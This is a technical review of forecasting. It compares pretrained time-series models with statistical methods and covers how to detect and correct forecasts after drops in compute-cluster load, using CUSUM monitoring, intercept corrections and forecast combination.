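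Pretrained forecasters may score well on benchmarks partly because they saw the data in training. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count by Marcel Meyer and others (2025), which found that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models had never appeared in any of the models' training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. A good score on a dataset seen in training is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will forecast a company's private data.

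### When the training data lack a daily cycle

A pretrained network's assumptions depend heavily on which patterns its training data contain. Sprangers and colleagues showed this with NHITS, a small network that forecast hourly M4 series poorly after training on about 1,000 artificial series. Even with better scaling, its error was about twice that of the seasonal naive forecast.

The main cause was a lack of daily cycles in the training data. Every periodic generator had a 24-hour season, but few generators were periodic. The median seasonal strength was 0.03 in the artificial data and 0.92 in the M4 series. The network's 48-hour input window contained two full daily cycles, but the network had not learned to use them well.

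The researchers then added daily and weekly cycles to most of the artificial series, which raised the median seasonal strength to 0.60. The network's error fell by 43% to 62%, depending on the length of the history, and the error of an ensemble of decision trees fell by 52% to 63%. Because only the cycles differed between the two training sets, this is strong evidence that the missing cycles caused most of the failure. Both models still had 1.3 to 2.5 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which an analyst can use if they know that a series has a daily cycle.

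On daily, monthly and quarterly series, pretraining helped when histories were short. With 16 to 36 values per series, the pretrained network's error was 26% to 34% lower than that of the same network trained only on M4 series. This advantage disappeared at 84 to 317 values, depending on the type of data, and with the full histories the pretrained network's error was 7% to 17% higher. A short round of further training on the M4 series raised the pretrained network's error by 26% to 45% at the shortest histories, so it did not combine the advantages of the two networks.

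However, exponential smoothing or the seasonal naive forecast was the most accurate method in nine of the ten combinations of frequency and history length the researchers report. Their networks had fewer than 200,000 weights, over a thousand times fewer than TimesFM-3, and very short input windows. The results show how training data can cause a failure, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy of large pretrained models.

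Large models may have the opposite gap in their training data. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) inspected the training data of two such models. Almost half of the datasets probably contain daily or weekly cycles, and the published examples of artificial series also tend to be cyclical. This should help a network forecast a cluster that is busy every afternoon, but it could also lead the network to predict a cycle in a cluster that switches on and off irregularly. The inspection alone cannot show whether this happens.

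### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the SimpleTimeBench benchmark to look for gaps in large models. The benchmark contains 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, waves, exponential growth and random noise. Three pretrained models (Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto) each received 208 values and forecast the next 48.

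The researchers conclude that Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai all hedge towards the historical mean. On trends and cycles, forecasts erred towards the mean 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, where 50% would be neutral. But this measure ignores the size of the errors. Chronos-2 erred towards the mean 98% of the time on straight lines, yet it forecast them almost perfectly, with only 1% of the error that forecasting the historical mean would produce.

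Chronos-2 underestimated the rate of exponential growth. Its error was 37% of the error from repeating the latest value, although a simple fitted curve could have been nearly exact. Further training on exponential series improved several measures by more than half, so the network can represent such growth, and its original training was at least partly responsible for the failure. Training on all 28 kinds of series brought only small gains. The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture but acknowledge that longer or different training might have solved the problem.

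All three models also made little use of a second series that already contained every value they had to forecast. This series was a copy of the first that ran 48 steps ahead. On random walks, adding it lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the latest value. When Chronos-2 instead received the future values directly, for the same dates as the forecast, it copied them almost perfectly.

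The difference matters for anticipating a drop in load. Chronos-2 can use a planned shutdown entered for tomorrow, because it is known future information. A job queue that empties an hour before the load falls is an early signal in another series, and the model may make little use of it. A test on the Delaware River, where changes at an upstream gauge reach the downstream one about 14 hours later, suggests that this also happens with real data. Adding the upstream readings lowered the MASE of DLinear, a small linear network trained on the river data, from 8.82 to 6.69, but lowered that of Chronos-2 only from 7.16 to 6.74.

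### Worst cases and average accuracy

A model that forecasts many series should be accurate on average and should not fail badly on any type. The nine-process simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues measures how badly a method can fail. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided each method's error by the best method's error. The table shows each method's largest ratio and its score on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. That score averages two error measures and equals 1 for a naive forecast with seasonal adjustment.

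| Method | Weights (millions) | Worst ratio in the simulation | M4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 330 | 1.31 | 0.862 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 200 | 2.18 | 0.864 |
| TiRex | 35 | 2.24 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 120 | 2.75 | 0.860 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 205 | 3.06 | 0.900 |
| Automatic ARIMA | – | 2.22 | 0.891 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | – | 3.00 | 0.868 |

Of the five pretrained models, only TimesFM-3 was never far from the best method. The worst cases of the other four were similar to automatic ARIMA's or worse, so pretraining on many series does not by itself protect against large errors. TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2 have almost the same M4 scores, so those scores do not show this difference.

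TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA also depends on the design of the simulation. ARIMA's worst ratio comes from the seasonal series with only two cycles, where the seasonal naive forecast was best because it was given the correct season length. When the statistical methods had to test for seasonality themselves, the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA, although ARIMA was no more accurate than before.

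The differences were small in the median combination, where TimesFM-3's error was within 1% of the best method's and automatic ARIMA's was within about 3%. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly worse in nine.

On the M4 series, four entries from 2018 scored better than every pretrained model. The best was FFORMA (0.831), which combines statistical forecasts using weights based on features of each series. Smyl's hybrid scored 0.848. TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had placed fifth to seventh in the competition. These gaps are uncertain because the entries' scores on this sample differ from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03, which is nearly the gap between FFORMA and TimesFM-3. Some pretrained models may also have had an advantage, because Chronos-Bolt's predecessor trained on these same series, apart from the 18 months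 in the test period.

To avoid this problem, Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period that begins after TimesFM-3's documented training data end. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the average of the three statistical forecasts both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. These differences were not statistically significant. The test also used only one forecast origin, so all the forecasts covered the same 18 months, and another period might produce a different ranking.

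TimesFM-3 was close to ARIMA on the typical series, with a median error of 0.426 against 0.411. A few large errors, where it extended a recent movement much too far, raised its mean. After the cuts in short-term interest rates in 2024, for example, it forecast that rates would fall much further. If a series drops and then settles at the new level, this can produce errors as large as those from forecasting a return to the old average.

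### Faults in the input

The results in *TS-Fault* are much less favourable to pretrained models. This June 2026 benchmark predates TimesFM-3 and compares 21 models on normal inputs and on the same inputs with artificial faults. Four of the models are statistical (ARIMA, ETS and two naive forecasts). Each input has 336 values and each forecast has 96. The ratios in the table are averages over six datasets, so they are not calculated by dividing the second column of errors by the first.

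| Model | Squared error, normal input | Squared error, faulty input | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Latest value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| ARIMA | 0.999 | 121.7 | 121 |
| ETS | 1.044 | 126.7 | 123 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |

Only TimesFM clearly fits the paper's conclusion that pretrained models are the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. It had the second-lowest error on clean data, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The fragility ranking also depends on which average is used. By the median increase in error, which is less sensitive to a few extreme cases, the transformer iTransformer did worst, TimesFM ranked 18th and Moirai 10th.

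Brief shocks and disturbed relations between series raised the median error by at most 18% for any model. All the extreme failures came from two other types of fault. In one, a sensor error spreads to related series. In the other, the benchmark replaces the end of the input with a different level, trend and seasonal pattern, then removes blocks of readings around the change. This resembles a drop, but the benchmark scores each forecast against the values that followed in the unaltered series.

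Suppose a load of 60 falls to 20 near the end of the input, but the values to be forecast are still around 60. A forecast of 20, which would be correct after a lasting drop, has a squared error of about 1,600. A model that ignores the drop has almost no error. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model ignores faulty readings, which is useful if a sensor may have failed. It does not measure how well a model adapts to a lasting drop, and models that adapt quickly will tend to score badly.

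The faults were also extreme. When a forecast repeats the latest value, its error reflects how far the fault has moved that value. The increase in squared error from 1.2 to 129.5 corresponds to a typical displacement of about 11 units, apparently standard deviations of the original series.

The limit on an LSTM's output probably explains much of its low ratio here, but it can also prevent the LSTM from following a real drop. The LSTM's error on normal inputs was 42% higher than TimesFM's. This result is a poor reason to choose an LSTM for a cluster with lasting drops.

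### Deciding whether to use a pretrained model

Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, used 30 datasets to test whether a few simple measurements of a series can show if a pretrained model is likely to outperform other methods. They compared six older pretrained models with ARIMA, ETS, the seasonal naive forecast and XGBoost, which they fitted to between 2% and 100% of the training data.

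The best pretrained model led at every amount of training data on 16 of the 30 datasets. Another method overtook it with at most 5% of the data on six datasets, and with at least 20% on the remaining eight. The researchers then tried to predict which of these three groups each dataset belonged to from its series length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation. Their predictions were right for 40.0% of the datasets, compared with 53.3% for always guessing the largest group.

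Thirty datasets are few for such a test, and a better set of features might work. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) studies a feature that was not among the four. But Ebrahim and colleagues had no more success when they tried to predict TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on each M4 series from the ten most similar simulated series. The correlation between predicted and actual advantage was only 0.06.

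Tan Jerome and Simon offer one rule, which is to start with a pretrained model, without training it further, when a series has fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality. Ten datasets met these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, the other methods were less accurate on four and had too few values to fit on the other six. With more data, the other methods became more accurate than the pretrained models on five of the ten. On one monthly dataset, ARIMA eventually reached a MASE of 0.602, against 2.061 for the best pretrained model. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison as data accumulate.

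The count of 16 datasets probably makes the pretrained models look better than they are. The researchers limited the season length in ARIMA and ETS to 24 steps, so neither model could represent the daily cycle in two of the 16 datasets, which have 96 readings a day.

For other series, the researchers recommend trying the statistical methods and XGBoost on 5% to 10% of the data. This would not work for the clusters, because 10% of 864 readings is 86, little more than one day of data and too little for any method to estimate a daily pattern. It would make more sense to fit each method to all the earlier data and compare forecasts from several later origins.

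Such a trial requires little computing. For seasonal series of 96 values, Ebrahim and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per forecast for TimesFM-3 on an ordinary processor with 12 threads and 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA on one core. The licence may be a bigger obstacle. TimesFM-3's weights are free only for non-commercial use, so a company that wants to use them to manage its clusters needs a separate agreement. The licences of TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 permit commercial use.

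## Adjusting the forecast after a drop

Whichever model a company uses, someone has to decide when and how to adjust it after a drop. A sensible order is to monitor the forecast errors, look for the cause when they change, and only then alter the model.

### Monitoring the errors

If a cluster's load normally varies by about 5 points, anyone will notice a fall from 60% to 20%. A fall from 60% to 55% is harder to see, because single readings of 55% were common before it too. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such small shifts by adding up errors in the same direction. Let $e_t$ be the forecast minus the reading, divided by the usual standard deviation of the errors. The sum for downward shifts is

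$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

and an alarm follows when it exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each time keeps the sum near zero while the forecast is right on average. A second sum, with the sign of $e_t$ reversed, covers upward shifts.

Suppose the forecast is a constant 60, the standard deviation is 5, $k$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 5. These are the first nine readings after a shift to 55:

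| Reading | 56 | 53 | 57 | 54 | 55 | 58 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at the ninth reading, three hours after the shift. No reading was more than 8 points below the forecast, so a rule that triggers only on a single error of three standard deviations would have missed the change. That rule takes about 44 readings on average to detect a shift of this size.

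Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect, because this gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The limit $h$ then determines the balance between the two. The table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors, with $k = 0.5$ and both sums running:

| Limit $h$ | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Readings between false alarms | The same in days |
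|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 59 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 169 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 469 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 16.3 | 9,556 | 133 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 8 adds two hours of delay and reduces false alarms from about one a week to fewer than one every four months. Starting the sum at half the limit instead of zero shortens the delay. With $h = 5$, SigmaXL, a statistics add-in for spreadsheets, gives an average delay of 6.35 readings with this head start and 10.38 without it. The head start slightly increases false alarms and helps only with a shift that is present from the beginning, so it suits the hours after someone adjusts a model, when they need to check whether the repair worked.

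Errors are often not independent, which makes false alarms more frequent than in the table. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) found that the one-step errors of the linear network DLinear were autocorrelated on all five datasets they checked. A practical solution is to run the CUSUM on old data without known shifts and raise $h$ until false alarms are rare enough.

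A forecaster that adapts quickly can also keep the CUSUM from detecting a shift. With exponential smoothing at a weight of 0.3, for example, the average errors after a shift of one standard deviation would raise the sum only to 0.7 before they fell below $k$. It is therefore worth monitoring a slower reference forecast too, such as the average load at that time of day over the past two weeks.

### Fault, passing event or lasting change

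An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a drop, and the quickest way to find it is often to check data outside the series. For example, a broken processor sensor doesn't affect memory use or network traffic, but when a customer leaves, processor use, memory use and network traffic all fall.

If a fault caused the drop, the analyst should mark the affected readings as missing. SARIMA software can forecast across gaps, and the seasonal terms then do not repeat the false drop the next day. If the drop came from a real but temporary event, the analyst should add a variable that is 1 during the event and 0 otherwise, so that the event does not lower the estimated mean.

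A model can forecast badly when it treats a passing event as a series of lasting changes. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) give an example in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. They fitted an autoregression with one lag to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, which included the collapse during the first lockdown. Software that searches for breaks then added three one-off variables and four step variables, which change value once and keep the new value. The extended model fitted the history closely, but over the next 18 months it forecast much worse than the plain autoregression, which had fitted the history badly.

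Treating March and April 2020 as one-off shocks gave better forecasts. The two shocks together push output about 25% below its usual level, and output then recovers about a fifth of the remaining gap each month because the model's lag weight is 0.79. The wrong description of the drop had fitted the past data better, but anyone who expected the lockdown to end had a reason to prefer one-off shocks.

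When nobody knows the date of a change, an analyst can search the data for it and then look for a cause. Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026) do this for climate policies and emissions from European road transport in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*. They show that the data are not enough to determine the exact date of a shift of fixed size, because step variables for neighbouring dates are almost identical. The search for a cause should therefore cover a range of dates.

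Outside information can also make a forecast worse. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes failures of a system that uses related information to adjust forecasts, in tests on data from PJM, a US electricity grid operator. Some adjustments went in the wrong direction, and some changed a forecast that was already accurate. Others were right at first but continued after the error had changed sign. Lowering all three days of a forecast because of a one-day shutdown would be this last kind of mistake.

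### Four ways to repair a statistical model

If the change looks lasting, the simplest remedy is to refit the model using only data from after the drop. This removes the old level but, as the estimation-window formula showed, leaves few readings for estimating the new level and even fewer for the daily pattern.

A step variable measures the change in level with its coefficient, so the model can still estimate the daily pattern and lag weights from the whole estimation window, including data from before the drop. The variable also prevents a differenced SARIMA model from repeating the drop a day later, because the model subtracts the step before taking differences. But this approach assumes that only the level has changed, and a cluster that loses two thirds of its load probably has a smaller daily swing as well.

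Castle and colleagues therefore also tried letting other coefficients change at each step. In a model of UK unemployment fitted to data from 1862 to 2009, step variables alone reduced the root mean squared error of later forecasts only from 0.67 to 0.65 percentage points. Allowing the coefficient on the previous year's unemployment to change in 1974 reduced it to 0.40. In a model of wage growth over the same years, however, step variables raised the error from 1.89 to 3.36, and it was still 2.59 when some coefficients could change. A step variable should therefore stay in the model only if it improves forecasts, even if it explains past data well.

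Intercept correction is faster because it needs no refitting. *Seeing into the Future* defines it as adding a recent forecast error to the model's constant. In the 60-to-20 example, the autoregression $12 + 0.8x_t$ kept forecasting 28 after the drop, an error of −8 each time. Adding −8 to the constant gives $4 + 0.8 \times 20 = 20$ for the next step. The correction also moves the model's mean to $4/(1-0.8) = 20$, which corrects the long-range forecasts. If the analyst instead subtracted 8 from the finished forecasts, the forecast for 20 steps ahead would still be 51.5.

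The correction has to use an error from a forecast made after the drop. The error at the first low reading is −40, but that reading has already lowered the next forecast from 60 to 28. Adding −40 as well would lower it to −12.

The fourth remedy is a differenced version of the same equation, which has no constant and therefore no mean to return to:

$$\hat{x}_{T+1} = x_T + 0.8\,(x_T - x_{T-1})$$

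This is the same as adding the whole latest error to the constant, so it also forecasts −12 after the first low reading and 20 after the second. Both methods can make the forecast much worse after a sensor fault. If the load is really still at 60, a forecast of −12 is 72 points too low, while the unadjusted model's 28 is only 32 too low.

All these corrections depend on readings from after the drop. The software paper *postshock* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates the size of the change from similar series. Suppose three other clusters lost 30, 40 and 50 points when the same customer moved away, and the analyst gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 according to their similarity. The analyst can then lower the forecast by the weighted average, 37 points, as soon as the move is known. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the choice of comparison clusters.

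### What the corrections cost in noise

As *postshock* recounts, Clements and Hendry showed in 1996 that intercept corrections can reduce bias but may increase the variance of forecast errors. We can calculate both effects for the cluster example. Suppose the load varies around its level with a standard deviation of 5 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, so the random error in each step has a variance of 9. The table shows each method's expected squared error. The figures after the drop assume five low readings and a step variable with the correct date.

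| Method | Next step, no drop | Far ahead, no drop | Next step, after drop | Far ahead, after drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoregression | 9 | 25 | 73 | 1,625 |
| Latest reading repeated | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Full intercept correction or differenced equation | 18 | 250 | 18 | 250 |
| Step variable | 9.3 | 33 | 9.3 | 33 |

If there was no drop, a full correction doubles the squared error at the next step and makes it ten times as large at long horizons, because a random error in the constant shifts the long-run mean by five times the size of that error. Repeating the latest reading increases the error much less. The step variable forecasts best after the drop, but it requires the date of the drop, and searching for that date would add some error.

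Averaging several errors from after the drop reduces the noise in an intercept correction, though it takes longer. Another option is to add only a share $\lambda$ of the latest error. If the model's lasting error is $b$ and the variance of its random errors is $\sigma^2$, the squared error at the next step is smallest with

$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With a variance of 9, the right correction is 88% of the latest error if the lasting error is 8 points, but only 31% if it is 2 points. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested such partial corrections on averages of quarterly forecasts. The best share was close to 30% and tended to be smaller at longer horizons, but the overall gains were minor. From 2022 to mid-2025, however, a correction using a share based on earlier data reduced the error by 12%.

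Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, treats this extra noise as a drawback of protecting the forecast against drops, and suggests that the protection is less worthwhile when data are frequent. If a cluster's load drops once a month, the drop affects one in 30 daily readings but only one in 2,160 readings taken every 20 minutes. For 20-minute data it therefore makes sense to correct the forecast only after an alarm. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, differencing, which protects the forecast permanently, sharply reduced the one-step error in about half the cases, but it often meant that the correctly specified model was no longer the most accurate.

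### Retraining or correcting a network

Nashold and Krishnan's LSTM took about 30 seconds to train, so the main obstacle to retraining it is a lack of new data. With an input window of six readings and a horizon of three, the analyst must wait nine readings, or three hours, for the first training example that falls entirely after the drop. A full day provides 64 such examples, compared with 856 from the original training period. Retraining on both sets together gives the new level little influence unless the analyst gives the new examples more weight. The analyst also needs to recalculate any stored scaling constants.

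Correcting the network's output can start sooner and does not require access to its weights. Kim and colleagues tested this on four trained or pretrained models that they left unchanged. Their system combines the original forecast with two corrected versions. One correction is learned from the training data and stays fixed, while the other keeps learning from new errors. After each update, the system multiplies each forecast's weight by $e^{-0.1\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the forecast's squared error relative to the original model's usual squared error, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two forecasts start with equal weights and have $\ell$ values of 1 and 0.5 at every update, the better one has a weight of 51% after one update, 73% after 20 and 92% after 50.

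Across seven datasets and four models, the combination reduced the error by up to 11.5% and increased it by at most 0.15%. Kim and colleagues then applied it to official day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, and it improved the average result in every zone. A single correction without the weights was much riskier and raised the squared error by up to 102% where the official forecast was most accurate.

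A system that waits for the complete outcome of each forecast before adjusting responds slowly to a drop if the horizon is long. With a horizon of 96 steps, it can't learn from the first forecast after the drop until 96 steps later. For the clusters, the delay would be three days for three-day forecasts and one hour for one-hour forecasts.

In *Learning the Context of Errors*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the forecasts of five pretrained models on eight datasets, using a small linear model that receives the recent readings and the original forecast. The correction reduced squared error by 6.3% on average. It lowered the error in 90% of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and the largest increase was 3.3%. In a test on six of the datasets, a version that received only past errors, as an intercept correction does, made forecasts 0.7% worse on average. This does not rule out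 intercept correction after a large drop, because the averages cover long periods in which there may have been nothing to correct. The paper leaves data with abrupt shifts to future work.

Bell, Carfi and colleagues point out in *CLOUDADV* (2026) that a pretrained model used without fitting it to the series (zero-shot) has no fitted weights that could become outdated. But its input can still contain readings from before the drop, and its training data may lead it to forecast a return to the old level. An analyst can remove those earlier readings, but this also removes the daily cycles they contain. Bell and colleagues did not test their argument with a controlled change in load.

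### Combining models in the Ontario study

When the remedy is uncertain, another option is to combine forecasters that react at different speeds. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, using 190 weekly counts of COVID-19 cases in Ontario from 2020 to 2023. They compared ARIMA with XGBoost and random forest, which both combine many decision trees. These two methods learn from examples, as neural networks do, but are not neural networks.

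The researchers selected peaks and troughs in the series, then refitted each model after one, two, three and four further weeks of data. ARIMA's error fell quickly with the added data, while the tree methods' error changed more gradually. But ARIMA's error also rose more steeply as the forecast horizon lengthened from one to six weeks. This may be because ARIMA extends recent movements, which helps just after a turn but can cause large errors over several weeks. Trees mostly average outcomes from their training data, which keeps their forecasts within the range of those outcomes.

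In a further test, ARIMA and XGBoost forecast the last two weeks of the series with lower percentage errors when trained only on data from March 2022 onward than when trained on earlier data too. Testing, vaccination and virus variants had all changed by then. But this comparison covers a single two-week period, so it only illustrates how older data can make forecasts worse.

The combined forecast is an average of the three models' forecasts, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, if the forecasts were 900 cases from ARIMA, 1,100 from the random forest and 1,200 from XGBoost, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 990 cases. Zou and colleagues chose separate weights for each horizon and each number of weeks after the turning point, by minimising the squared percentage error of forecasts for dates outside the training data. The combination had the lowest error at every horizon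 and one of the lowest at each stage after a turning point.

These results are weak evidence that the weighting itself helps. The study does not compare it with a simple average of the three forecasts. The method also needs 24 sets of weights, one for each of the four stages at each of the six horizons. That is a lot to estimate from one series with few turning points, and the researchers identified those points only afterwards. The paper does not state whether they scored the combined forecast on the same forecasts they used to set its weights, which would favour the combination.

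The published errors are hard to interpret too, because the researchers rescaled them within each period so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Errors of 10%, 11% and 12% would look the same as errors of 10%, 50% and 90%.

A weighted average of forecasts cannot correct an error that all the models share. If the load has fallen to 20 and three models forecast 28, 48 and 60, their average is at least 28 whatever the weights. Combining forecasts therefore works best when at least one model adapts quickly. Otherwise, the average still needs a correction.

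### Choosing by the cost of errors

The most accurate forecast does not always lead to the best decision. Bell and colleagues built a system that advises engineers on the size of virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that customers rent. They tested it on seven machines over 196 days. The table compares Chronos-2, used without training, with TSMixer, a small network trained separately for each machine and horizon. It gives each model's MASE for processor load and available memory, and how many of 28 recommendations were for a smaller machine.

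| Horizon | Model | MASE, processor | MASE, memory | Advice to downsize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Chronos-2 | 0.92 | 5.76 | 22 |
| Day | TSMixer | 1.26 | 13.00 | 21 |
| Week | Chronos-2 | 0.63 | 4.49 | 22 |
| Week | TSMixer | 0.71 | 3.79 | 22 |
| Month | Chronos-2 | 0.58 | 3.28 | 23 |
| Month | TSMixer | 0.56 | 2.67 | 24 |

Chronos-2 was less accurate on memory over a week and on both measures over a month, but the advice was similar. The recommended sizes would have cut the monthly bill from about $1,503 to $708. On the machines the system advised making smaller, the load exceeded the safe limit at most 1.5% of the time.

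Part of this agreement comes from the sizing rule. The system uses the higher of the 95th percentiles of past load and forecast load, and aims to keep processor load below 85%. A machine with four processors and a 95th percentile of 30% needs $4 \times 0.30/0.85 = 1.4$ processors, so two are enough. Six of the seven machines had an average processor load of about 10% or less, so downsizing was an easy decision with almost any forecast.

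The rule also deliberately responds slowly to a drop. If the load falls from 60% to 20%, the past 95th percentile stays near 60% until more than 95% of the history comes from after the drop. Until then, even a perfect forecast of 20% does not change the recommended size. This protects against shortages, but a company that wants to save money soon after a drop would need a shorter history or a different rule.

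Unequal costs can change which model is better. Suppose model A is 3 points too high half the time and 3 points too low the other half, while model B is exactly right nine times out of ten but misses a surge of 20 points the tenth time. B has the lower MAE, 2 against 3. But if each point of missing capacity costs 5 and each point of spare capacity costs 1, adding a safety margin of 3 points to A's forecasts lowers its average cost to 3, because A is then 6 points too high half the time and otherwise exact. B costs 10 on average, and a margin does not help because the company would pay for it in all the hours without a surge. With these errors, A with its margin is the better choice once missing capacity costs more than 1.5 times as much as spare capacity.

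The same calculation applies to a drop from 60 to 20. If the company keeps the old capacity and the drop lasts, it wastes 40 points. If it reduces capacity and the load returns, the cluster is 40 points short. Because shortages are five times as expensive as unused capacity, the company should reduce capacity only when the drop has more than a five-in-six chance of lasting. If only 30% of such drops last, it should wait after the first low reading, even if another model would have forecast the new level correctly.
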